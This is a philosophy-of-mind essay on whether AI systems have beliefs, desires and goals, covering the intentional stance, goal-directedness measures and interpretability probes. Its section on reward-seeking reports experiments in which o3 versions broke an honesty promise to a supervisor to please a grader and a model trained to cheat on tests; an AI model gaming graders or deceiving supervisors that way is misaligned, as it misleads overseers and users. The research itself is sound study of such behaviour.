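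Which account is most useful depends on the task. In *Minds, models and mechanisms*, Hochstein (2012) compares two models of water. Scientists treat water as a collection of molecules when they study diffusion, but a model that treats it as a continuous fluid works better for flow through pipes, even though it leaves out the molecules. Hochstein calls a model "phenomenological" if it describes and predicts what a system does without breaking the system into parts. He argues that intentional psychology, which explains behaviour by beliefs and desires, is such a model. It relies on assumptions about rationality, so people can use it where they have nothing to measure.

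Hochstein accepts that such models are limited as explanations. They work under certain conditions but don't show why they work there or when they will fail. The opponent who expected the computer to take the rook was relying on such a model when it failed. But these models also help researchers find mechanisms. Bush and colleagues, for example, looked for future moves in the Sokoban agent's activations because they had first asked whether it was planning. Pöyhönen, a philosopher of science, similarly argues that mental terms can help neuroscientists break a capacity down into functions, though the terms sometimes explain nothing. If we say that a network recognises cheese because one of its parts recognises cheese, we still have to explain how the part does it.

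An accurate model may also take too much work to use. Dennett imagines two gamblers betting on the next item in a series. One uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. The other has found some order in those errors and makes fewer, but has to work much harder for each prediction. The first gambler may end up just as rich by placing more bets.

A true mechanistic account doesn't in general rule out an intentional one. In another of Dennett's examples, a restaurant puts up a "Free Lunch" sign. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning will affect the crowd more than changing the colour of the letters. Light and nerve signals are involved at every step, but it is also true that people come because of what they believe about lunch.

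Although mechanisms and beliefs are compatible in general, a mechanistic account can refute a particular claim about what a system wants or believes. For example, the findings of Taufeeque and colleagues count against the natural idea that the Sokoban agent takes short routes to lose fewer points.

### Judging a decision by its reasons

People affected by a decision often want to know whether it was justified. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals is often enough for this. For example, a council might explain that it banned tall buildings because it wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed the ban was necessary. This is more helpful than scans of the councillors' brains would be. Zerilli thinks we should usually accept the same kind of explanation from a neural network that does an official's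 job. The explanation may be highly idealised, but it has to be short enough to understand and has to predict the network's decisions much better than chance, including decisions about new cases.

One of his examples is a network that rates how likely prisoners are to reoffend. Suppose it has learned to give a high-risk rating to people over 21 whose offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness, and to people with many past offences. If we treat these generalisations as its beliefs, we can predict that it will give a low rating to a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence scores 7. If it also treated Hispanic heritage as a sign of high risk, knowing this would be enough to challenge a rating in court, even without knowing the network's weights.

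Zerilli recognises that an explanation has to name the factors that were at work, but he is too optimistic in relying on successful prediction to verify that it does. He mentions a real risk-rating tool that uses 137 variables. Researchers could predict its ratings from just age and number of previous convictions, but it doesn't follow that those two variables produce the ratings.

A tool might rate people's risk by postcode in a town where most people with many convictions live in one district. The explanation "it believes that repeat offenders are high-risk" would predict most of its ratings, but would hide the good grounds for complaint that someone from that district with no convictions would have. To uncover the problem, one would have to change the postcode while keeping the convictions the same. Zerilli accepts that some decisions need a deeper explanation but regards them as exceptions.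 Misleading correlations like this one may be too common for such decisions to be exceptional. The maze agent's training, for example, gave no way to tell whether it had learned to go towards cheese or towards a corner.

### The doctor's problem

Queloz and Beckmann make the stronger claim that people who rely on language models can't avoid asking what the models understand. They direct it partly against "deflationists", who hold that we should describe these models in mathematical or statistical terms. They count the linguist Emily Bender and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan as deflationists. They call their reply the reintroduction argument.

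A doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient and gets an unexpected diagnosis has to decide whether to trust it. A deflationist can correctly tell her that the model converted the text into numbers, passed them through many layers and produced probabilities for the next word, but this would be equally true if the diagnosis were ridiculous. Calling the process "pattern-matching" doesn't help her either, because she needs to know whether the patterns reflect how diseases cause symptoms or only how words tend to occur together.

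Looking at the model's record instead might not help her, because a model could score 95% on a test of medical diagnosis by using shortcuts that fail for her patient. Its record with similar patients would be more informative, but which patients count as similar depends on what disease this patient has, which is what she is trying to find out.

So the doctor has to ask about the process behind the answer. She might ask whether it responds to the factors that make a difference to the disease, whether it would still work if irrelevant details changed, or whether the model's answers about symptoms, complications and treatment fit together. Philosophers have based accounts of understanding on each of these criteria. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that if the doctor uses them to decide how far to trust each output, she is using the concept of understanding, or a close descendant of it, whatever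 she calls it.

They illustrate the kind of evidence she would want with an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. This is a good answer because the symptoms point to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect vision. But the model might have produced it just because the words for these symptoms often appear together.

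Lindsey and colleagues traced which internal features activated which others and found that the path to the answer went through features representing preeclampsia, a word not in the prompt. When they suppressed these features, the model's leading suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a biliary disorder, another diagnosis it had represented. This is good evidence of how the model arrived at this answer, but Queloz and Beckmann say it supports trust only for this type of diagnosis in this type of case.

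### Does the doctor need mental concepts?

The reintroduction argument also applies to explanations that describe only matrix multiplications. The weights determine what happens when researchers suppress a feature, but nobody can see this by looking at the weights, just as nobody can see the chess game by looking at single cells. The arithmetic also doesn't settle which diagnosis is correct or which activations represent preeclampsia, so the doctor needs a standard of correctness and an interpretation of the model's internal states.

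But a deflationist can accept all this without saying that the model understands anything. The doctor needs to know which internal states track the disease, whether they control the answer, and for which patients the process is reliable, and these are all questions about function. Harbours once relied on mechanical tide predictors, which had a wheel for each of several regular influences of the Moon and the Sun and added up the wheels' motions to give the height of the sea. The wheels corresponded to causes of the tides, and the machine worked for dates on which nobody had tested it. A harbourmaster who knew this had much the same kind of reason to trust the machine as the doctor wants for trusting the model. Either the machine understood tides, in which case understanding is a very modest achievement, or we can have such reasons without the concept of understanding.

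Queloz and Beckmann's definition supports this reading. They say a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from "sound circuitry". This means that its internal states and processes match the relevant structure of the subject closely enough to give reliable answers, that the case activates them in the right way, and that they control the output. The definition doesn't mention beliefs, desires or consciousness. They say they want to revise the ordinary concept of understanding and drop the implications that don't hold for language models. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether to keep the word "understanding".

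The deflationists' best argument is that the word "understands" encourages people to expect too much. Queloz and Beckmann report a case in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that lines one and three rhyme in an ABAB poem. When it had to complete such a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked, it correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme. We normally expect someone who understands a rhyme scheme to be able to follow it. The longer description "good at explaining rhyme schemes but unreliable at following them" is therefore less likely to mislead than "understands rhyme schemes".

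The reintroduction argument therefore shows that we need to talk about functions, correctness and what internal states stand for, but not that we need mental concepts in any richer sense. "Understanding" may still be a convenient word for people who remember that using it leaves open whether a system understands in that richer sense.

### Many mechanisms, one answer

Queloz and Beckmann think cases like the rhyme reflect how language models work. They call the models "polyphonic", meaning that many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, one pathway produces an estimate of around 92 and another computes the last digit, 5. The model needs both results to get 95.

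Mechanisms can also replace one another. Researchers gave GPT-2 Small, an early language model, a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. Certain attention heads copy the name "Mary" into the answer, and when the researchers suppressed one of these heads, others in later layers took over. Chen and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a given task alone, discouraging the reuse of connections already found. They found several sets with little overlap, and no connection was indispensable.

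In other cases, the mechanisms compete. Rai and colleagues (2025) studied models that made mistakes in balancing parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones could raise accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. Judged by its answers alone, such a model would seem unable to do the task, although it contained mechanisms that could. Answers can also make a model seem more capable than it is. Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and it did so reliably. But it relied partly on actors' names, and swapping one name for another often reversed its classification.

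This also makes mechanistic evidence harder to interpret. When a well-understood circuit is inactive, the model may still be producing a sound answer by another route. A crude shortcut may be part of a sound method, like the estimate of 92 in the addition. A correct explanation of one mechanism may therefore leave out others that matter just as much.

Conflicts between a model's mechanisms make it harder to say what the model as a whole understands or believes. Dennett's intentional stance doesn't require one mechanism behind each belief. In *Real Patterns*, he argues that the order we see in people's behaviour could be the combined effect of very many small processes, with no single orderly process behind it. But the stance treats the model as one agent with one set of beliefs, which works only if the mechanisms produce consistent behaviour. Queloz and Beckmann describe a circuit that correctly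 detects whether an argument is valid from its form, while other mechanisms respond to whether its content is plausible. As a result, the model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples if the premises are absurd. If we ask whether this model knows that arguments of that form are valid, the answer depends on which arguments we give it.

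## Does successful prediction from beliefs and goals show that a system has them?

Interpretationists think that it does. In their view, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that an observer can interpret as rational given those beliefs and desires, without needing to know what is inside the system. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) names Dennett and the philosopher Donald Davidson as examples. Dennett wrote in 1981 that a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". If so, competing mechanisms inside a language model affect whether it has beliefs only to the extent that they make its behaviour harder to interpret.

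The standard objection is that the view counts too many systems as having beliefs. We can predict a thermostat by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder, but hardly anyone thinks that a thermostat believes anything. Pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable is enough for having beliefs, seems to imply that the thermostat has them. Supplemented interpretationism adds conditions. One, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute to Dennett, is that beliefs and desires must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does.

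The thermostat fails this test, or at best ties, because "if the temperature is below the setting, heat" is as short as any description of what the thermostat wants and predicts the same behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) places two of Dennett's other examples on either side of the thermostat. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, so a mechanical description does better. The network that proposes moves in the go program AlphaGo is at the other extreme. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short.

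*Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) sets out another answer from Dennett. The thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if we connected it to other sensors and switches, so very little about the mechanism makes its states be about temperature. Swapping the connections becomes harder if the device has several ways of sensing temperature, or a general visual system, because its inner organisation then has to suit its surroundings. Dennett sees no point in this progression at which real representation begins. On this view the thermostat has a very minimal sort of belief, though it has none by the stricter test.

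### Language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents have beliefs and desires on any plausible version of interpretationism. A language agent is a language model inside a larger program that stores observations, goals and plans as text. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, which Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each agent starts with a written backstory. The program records what the agent observes, and the language model rates the importance of these memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One agent's backstory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked them what activities they would like and included their ideas in the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it would be very hard to explain what these conversations had in common without mentioning the party.

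A critic could explain the behavior more simply by saying that the program pastes a sentence about a party into the model's prompt and the model produces text that fits. This is true, but to predict the invitations we still have to ask what someone who wanted to hold a party would sensibly do, which is to take the intentional stance again. A stronger objection is that a writer can make a character plan a party without the writer wanting one. An interpretationist would probably reply that the agent brings about a party in the world it inhabits, rather than only describing one, and that wanting a party requires nothing more. Someone who rejects this reply needs a different theory of desire.

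One can also use the intentional stance without being an interpretationist. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask when a system behaves as if it were an agent, and they leave open whether real agency requires more. The sense in which a thermostat behaves like an agent is then worth explaining, even if the thermostat lacks something important.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, is more of a realist. He thinks that if the intentional stance explains a system well, this is evidence that the system is an agent, but it isn't what makes the system one. Similarly, his driving licence is evidence that he can drive, but it doesn't make him able to. If he is right, further evidence about how a system works could overturn a verdict based on successful prediction. That is harder to make sense of if successful prediction is all there is to having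 beliefs.

### A robot at eight junctions

Whichever of these views is right, we need to know how much better an attribution of goals has to predict, and better than what. Suppose a delivery robot comes to eight junctions and turns right at each of them. Each time, its charging station is also to the right. One hypothesis is that the robot is heading for the charger but takes a wrong turn one time in ten, so it gives each turn we observed a probability of 0.9. Another is that the robot is a device that turns at random, which gives each turn a probability of 0.5. The probabilities of all eight turns are

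heading for the charger: 0.9⁸ = 0.43

turning at random: 0.5⁸ = 0.0039

The evidence therefore favours the goal hypothesis by about 110 to 1. If we initially thought the two hypotheses were equally likely, we should now be about 99% confident in the goal hypothesis. If we initially thought it was ten times less likely than the alternative, the odds are now 11 to 1 in its favour. If one of the eight turns had been to the left, the factor would have been 12 instead of 110.

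But the robot could also be a device that simply keeps right nine times in ten. This hypothesis also gives each turn a probability of 0.9, so the evidence doesn't favour either hypothesis over the other, and another eighty junctions of the same kind wouldn't change that. The figure of 110 to 1 is good evidence that the robot doesn't turn at random, but it isn't evidence that the robot has a goal unless we can exclude simple rules like keeping right.

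### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues compare whole families of hypotheses in this way. They define a device as something we describe directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent as something we describe by what it tries to achieve. They give each family a prior probability of one half and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an observed path came from an agent.

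In their test, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on what is in front of it and its last move. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves, so 4²⁴ devices (about 280 trillion) are possible, even before allowing for occasional slips. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons by the shortest route and makes mistakes at some unknown rate.

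When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were over 900 to 1 that it was an agent. Mistakes didn't necessarily count against agency. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent, because reaching the balloon at all was hard.

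Other results depended on which hypotheses were available. In one path, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon, then change its mind and go to another. The device hypothesis predicted this path much better when an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, but the agent hypothesis did overwhelmingly better once agents could occasionally switch goals.

Orseau and colleagues' calculation classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device. They think the simple rule of turning at walls makes the triangle seem less like an agent, though they admit it is tempting to say that it wants to avoid walls. However, the only goals included in the calculation involved balloons, so it never compared this rule with a goal of avoiding walls.

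Including every possible program among the devices, with each extra bit of length halving a program's prior probability, would not remove this dependence. Some of these programs work out the best action for a goal and then take it, so any agent can also be described as a device by adding the bits needed to specify how it works out its actions. If this took 20 extra bits, the odds in favour of an agent could never exceed about a million to 1, however long we watched. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs for computation time as well, which would further lower the prior probability of devices that work out their actions this way.

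### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, instead of classifying systems as agents or devices. In its simplest example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is on each side half the time. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.

They compare it with model mice that choose each move with a probability proportional to e^(βU). U is 1 for the move that gets the cheese and −1 for the other move, and β measures how reliably the mouse picks the better move. A mouse with β = 0 moves at random, and one with an infinite β always gets the cheese. For each level of success, this formula gives the most random behaviour that achieves it, so using it means assuming as little as possible about the mouse apart from its goal. The best fit here is β = ln 2, because e^β is then 2 and e^(−β)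 is ½, so the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8.

The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's moves, minus the same average for a coin flip:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal over random choice. A score of 0.19 means that each move multiplies the odds in favor of a goal by about 1.2 on average, which gives odds of roughly 7 to 1 after ten moves. A score of 0.69 means that each move doubles the odds, which gives 1,024 to 1 after ten moves.

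Multiplying all the utilities by the same number doesn't change the score, which is sensible because the units are arbitrary. A system scores zero for any goal its actions can't affect. More surprisingly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, since consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

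This measure's only baseline is random choice, so the score depends heavily on the situations in which we observe the system. A mouse that always goes right scores zero in the example, because it gets the cheese only half the time. If the cheese were always on the right, the same mouse would score 0.69.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticise the measure on other grounds. One is that the same behaviour may fit several goals. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under a certain number of minutes, and if the player always wins quickly, the record may fit both goals equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard also show that if two mice respond to each other's moves, the diagram of causes contains loops, which the standard method doesn't allow. They conclude that nobody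 can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score only shows how well a particular model fits a system.

This is partly right. Researchers have to choose the goals, the rivals and the situations, and different choices give different scores. But once they have chosen, the score depends only on how the system behaves. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse that always goes right, wherever the cheese is, scores zero.

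### Beliefs for every system

McGregor and colleagues show how little it takes for some attribution of goals and beliefs to fit a system. They represent an attribution as an imagined environment, which doesn't have to resemble the real one, and a signal of success. The system counts as believing it is in the imagined environment and wanting success to occur at least once. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour is the best possible way to achieve that goal, given that belief.

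They prove that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. For example, we can treat any system as believing that it will fail whatever it does, which makes all behaviour equally good. But any system that doesn't act randomly also has an attribution under which its actual behaviour is the only optimal one. Take a robot that always turns right. We can say that it wants a prize and believes that each right turn gives it another chance of winning, while a single left turn ends the game. If it can't tell whether it has already won, it should keep turning right for ever.

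They also show that this sort of attribution can remain consistent over time. If some beliefs fit the system's behaviour now, updating them by Bayes' rule as it receives new information gives beliefs that fit its later behaviour. The only oddity is that the update must also assume that the system hasn't succeeded yet, which makes some sense because what it does next matters only in that case. The result doesn't always hold for systems with limited memory.

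This is a problem for pure interpretationism. If a system had beliefs whenever some goal and some beliefs would make its behaviour rational, everything would have beliefs, and there would usually be many equally good accounts of what they were. An interpretationist therefore needs to say which attributions count, perhaps by requiring that they be simple, fit the system's real surroundings and predict better than the alternatives.

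McGregor and colleagues stress that mechanistic and intentional descriptions are two ways of explaining the same behaviour, not competing hypotheses. This is compatible with Orseau and colleagues' method, despite the apparent conflict, because a goal competes with only some mechanical descriptions. For example, "the robot keeps right" competes with "the robot is heading for the charger" because they predict different turns when the charger is on the left. A full description of the robot's circuits competes with neither, and would show which of them is correct.

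### The ninth junction

In a comment on jbkjr's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that the intentional stance can't support arguments about AI risk, because these arguments concern what a system would do in situations nobody has yet observed. Shah thinks that if "it has this goal" just means that the intentional stance has predicted the system's behaviour well so far, we need some other reason to expect the predictions to hold in new situations. That reason could come from, for example, details of how the system works or an analysis of what kinds of solution training tends to produce.

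jbkjr replies that we can require the attribution to predict behaviour in new situations as well. Suppose that the robot comes to a ninth junction and the charger is on the left. The goal hypothesis now gives a left turn a probability of 0.9, while the hypothesis that the robot keeps right gives it 0.1. If the robot turns left, the odds go from even to 9 to 1 in favour of the goal, and a second such turn makes them 81 to 1. Two well-chosen junctions are more informative than eighty of the old kind. For the same reason, researchers learned more about the maze-solving network when they moved the cheese away from its usual corner.

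However, jbkjr also accepts that a model of a system's beliefs and goals will generalise well only if it closely matches the processes that cause the behaviour, and that this takes further assumptions about how the system works. Shah agreed with this reply, so the two disagree mainly about whether to call the intentional stance the foundation of our concept of agency. In practice, some situations are much harder to set up than a ninth junction. Nobody can safely test what an AI system would do if people could no longer control it, so predictions about this have to rest partly on knowledge of its inner workings.

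### Whom does the model serve?

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader usually scores a language model's work. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that serves the grader and a model that serves users will behave identically. To tell these apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained models to believe that the grader and users want different things.

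They gave the models this information through training rather than in the prompt, because a model may not believe a prompt or may realise that it is a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 realised that the prompt was a test and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer. They trained two copies of each model on about 9,000 invented documents per copy, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another, and in the other copy's documents these preferences are reversed. The documents describe what the grader and the users like but not how AI models behave, so the model can't just imitate what it reads. If the two copies then write different code, the difference shows whose preferences they follow.

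The documents have to describe both sides because a model may otherwise act as if everyone agrees. When Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents about only EU law, it treated the leadership as supporting EU law and wrote its code accordingly. When the documents described both sides, the method correctly identified whom they had trained each of three test models to please.

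They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking its promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading documents in which the grader rewarded task completion and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and 9% of the time after reading documents in which these were reversed. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The choice of documents therefore changed the odds of breaking the promise by a factor of about 68 for the late version and 2 for the earlier one. The late version broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading the first set, and the belief that the grader rewards honesty made it much more honest.

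Across fourteen coding tests, o3 sided more with the grader as training went on, while results in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests increased the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. The amount or kind of reinforcement learning may explain the difference, but so far this is a guess.

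Højmark and colleagues need the word "belief", and they use it in a fairly definite sense. To count as a belief, information has to change what the model does, as it would if the model took the information to be true. Repeating a claim when asked isn't enough. In their early experiments, models often answered direct questions correctly but ignored the information when writing code. This sense of belief is close to List's condition for a mental state to cause an action, which is that the action wouldn't occur without the state and would occur with it in similar circumstances. It doesn't require the model to be conscious of anything.

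Association alone might explain the results. The documents link the word "grader" with a style of code, and reinforcement learning may have strengthened the link between coding tasks and graders. The promise task is harder to explain this way, especially since the model's written reasoning often mentioned the choice between honesty and what the grader rewards. A stronger test would have the grader reward a result that the documents describe but that requires steps they never mention, since an association with the result wouldn't supply those steps.

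Højmark and colleagues make no similar claim about desire. They deliberately define reward-seeking to include both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants approval only so that its developers won't change it.

### Traits that spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for explaining how training makes some traits, such as sensitivity to the grader, more common in a model. The framework explains this as selection, which doesn't require assuming that the model believes or wants anything.

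The following example of selection leaves out most of what happens in real training. Suppose a trait appears in 20% of a model's attempts at a task. Attempts with the trait earn an average reward of 0.9 and the others earn 0.6, so the overall average is 0.66. If each round of training multiplies the trait's share by the ratio of its average reward to the overall average, the share becomes 0.2 × 0.9/0.66 = 27% after one round and 36% after two. The calculation would be the same whether the trait was a habit of writing short functions or a habit of asking what the grader wants.

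Reward-seeking in particular might spread because more varied training favours it. *Physics of RL* supports this hypothesis with a toy model, in which sufficiently varied training makes reasoning about reward dominant even if it is rare at the start. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works for only one kind of task can earn a reward in at most 100 attempts, but working out what the grader rewards could help in all 1,000. With a hundred kinds of task, the trick can earn a reward in at most ten attempts, while the general strategy could still help in all 1,000.

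Selection can explain why a trait spreads without attributing beliefs to the model, but it doesn't show which trait has spread. A model that has learned many separate tricks may earn as much reward as one that works out what the grader rewards. To tell them apart, researchers have to change what the model takes the grader to reward and see whether its behaviour changes to match. For this test they need the concept of "belief" in Højmark and colleagues' sense.

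## What would make an inner state a belief, a desire or an intention?

Højmark and colleagues counted information as a belief if it changes a model's behavior in the way that taking it to be true would. Representationalists, such as the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, have a stricter standard, on which a model believes that the grader rewards honesty only if some state inside it represents the grader as rewarding honesty and plays the causal role of a belief. Researchers could in principle find such a state by examining the model's internals. If they did, their mechanistic explanation would include a belief among the parts it describes.

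In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask separately whether an inner state has content and whether it plays the role of a belief or desire. Theories of content variously require that a state carry information about the world, affect behaviour, take part in sensible reasoning, share a structure with what it represents, or result from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the inner states of language models meet all of these conditions. They are less sure that these states play the role of beliefs and desires, because that role also requires guiding action in a stable way.

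### A log of thoughts

Much research on language models looks for internal patterns that correspond to concepts, such as one that is active whenever the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that finding concepts is not enough to tell what a system represents. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Knowing the full proposition still doesn't settle the system's attitude toward it. A system that represents the proposition that a war has broken out might believe it, have it as a goal, or be supposing it to see what would follow.

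Chalmers therefore wants researchers to identify propositional attitudes, which are attitudes towards a proposition, such as belief or desire. His long-term challenge, which he calls thought logging, is to build a tool that records a system's most relevant attitudes over time. For the Sokoban agent, an entry might be "believes that the box is on square 1, intends to push it right".

The idea goes back to 1974, when the philosopher David Lewis asked how to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, given all the physical facts about him. Donald Davidson's version allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour. Nobody has ever had all the physical facts about a person, but researchers who study a neural network have every weight and activation.

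The log would mostly contain occurrent attitudes, which are active at a particular moment and which Chalmers locates in a network's activations. Dispositional attitudes persist when they are not active, as when a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, these would be in the weights. Goldstein and Levinstein use this distinction to answer an argument based on the philosopher Grace Helton's view that beliefs must be able to change in response to strong counter-evidence. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but its activations change when the prompt contains new information.

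As well as beliefs and desires, Chalmers allows for generalised attitudes, which a system can have even if it has no mind. For example, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70. Counting these makes it easier to start a log of a system's attitudes, but it postpones the question of which entries are beliefs.

### A board the network never saw

In 2024, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions for counting a system's inner states as beliefs, summarised in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026). The states should generally be true where we would expect the system to get things right (accuracy). They should also be consistent with one another (coherence), work in the same way across different subjects (uniformity), and typically help to produce what the system does (use).

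A network that predicts moves in the board game Othello meets several of these conditions. Li and colleagues trained it on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or any description of the board. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A square can change colour several times in a game, so the list of moves doesn't directly show the current board. Still, probes could read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%, or about one wrong square per board.

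This alone doesn't show that the network represents the board. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, the activations might contain only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from it. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations. Suppose it is black's turn and a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If we edit the activations so that the middle disc counts as black, the network should no longer predict that move, unless the move also traps a white disc along another line. The network's predictions changed to match such edits, even when the edited board could never occur in a real game. This is good evidence of use and some evidence of coherence, although later work suggests that the network also relies on a collection of rules of thumb.

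Friedman and Duede note that a probe's results also depend heavily on whether researchers label discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". The network predicts both players' moves in turn, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. A probe for black and white could therefore miss a representation that the network uses constantly.

The network does worst on uniformity because it only deals with Othello. It can use its record of the board to predict moves, but not to comment on the game or decide whether to resign. In this respect, the record is more like the state of Evans's rat, which only makes the rat avoid a food, than like a person's belief that the food is poisonous.

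### Telling true from false

Because language models deal with many subjects, researchers have looked for a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones across subjects. If a model used such a direction in its processing, the direction might distinguish what the model believes from what it merely represents.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on a model's activations for true and false statements and reported that it could tell the two kinds of statement apart. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that such probes fail on negated statements. A probe that correctly classifies "Paris is in France" as true may misclassify "Paris is not in Spain".

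Bürger and colleagues later proposed an explanation. They found one direction that separates true from false in all statements and another whose sign depends on whether the statement is negated. A probe trained only on statements without "not" would learn to rely on both directions. With invented numbers, for example, it might add a statement's value along the first direction to twice its value along the second.

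| Statement | General direction | Direction that flips with "not" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The probe gets the first two statements right and the last two wrong, but a probe that used only the general direction would get all four right. Bürger and colleagues found that the general direction also works for new topics. Marks and Tegmark had reported that, in sufficiently large models, truth probes trained on one set of statements also work on others, and that changing a model's activations can make it treat a false statement as true.

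These repairs help with accuracy and uniformity. But Friedman and Duede point out that a probe for truth might instead detect what is reasonable, what most people believe or what experts believe. Testing the probe on common misconceptions, which are false but widely believed, would distinguish some of these possibilities.

The evidence that models use such representations is weaker. Intervening on a direction can change how a model classifies a statement, but this doesn't show that the model uses the same direction when it gives travel advice or writes code. Goldstein and Levinstein regard it as an open question whether models mark statements as true and rely on these marks to generate text.

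A model may also contain information that it could use but usually doesn't. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studies what people are trying to achieve with a message. Probes could read this intent from the models' activations several layers before it affected the output, but some models still answered only the literal message. Steering the models along a closely related direction made them act on the intent, whereas in Luo and colleagues' grid experiments, pushing along the probe's direction hardly helped. Herrmann and Levinstein require that a belief *typically* guide output, so a state that guides it only after researchers intervene would not qualify.

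### Desires and intentions

A desire for something should dispose a system to bring it about, given what the system believes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give similar conditions for a state to be a desire. It must have a content that the world can satisfy or fail to satisfy, it must have causal powers, and common-sense generalisations about desire must be largely true of it. Cappelen and Dever, who think that language models have desires, use a longer list from the philosopher Tim Schroeder. On that list, someone who desires something also tends to be pleased when it seems to be so, to believe that it is good, and to notice information that bears on it. A system needs to meet only enough of these conditions, so a lack of pleasure would not by itself rule out desire.

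Beliefs describe the world, whereas desires and intentions direct action. According to Ward (2026), what makes a directive state a representation is that it helps explain how a system achieves a particular outcome when conditions vary. The Sokoban agent's route channels plausibly qualify, because the agent replaces blocked routes and still gets its boxes to the targets. But they are better candidates for intentions than for desires. Nobody has found a separate state that sets the agent's aim and that could be changed to make the agent use the same planning to keep boxes away from targets.

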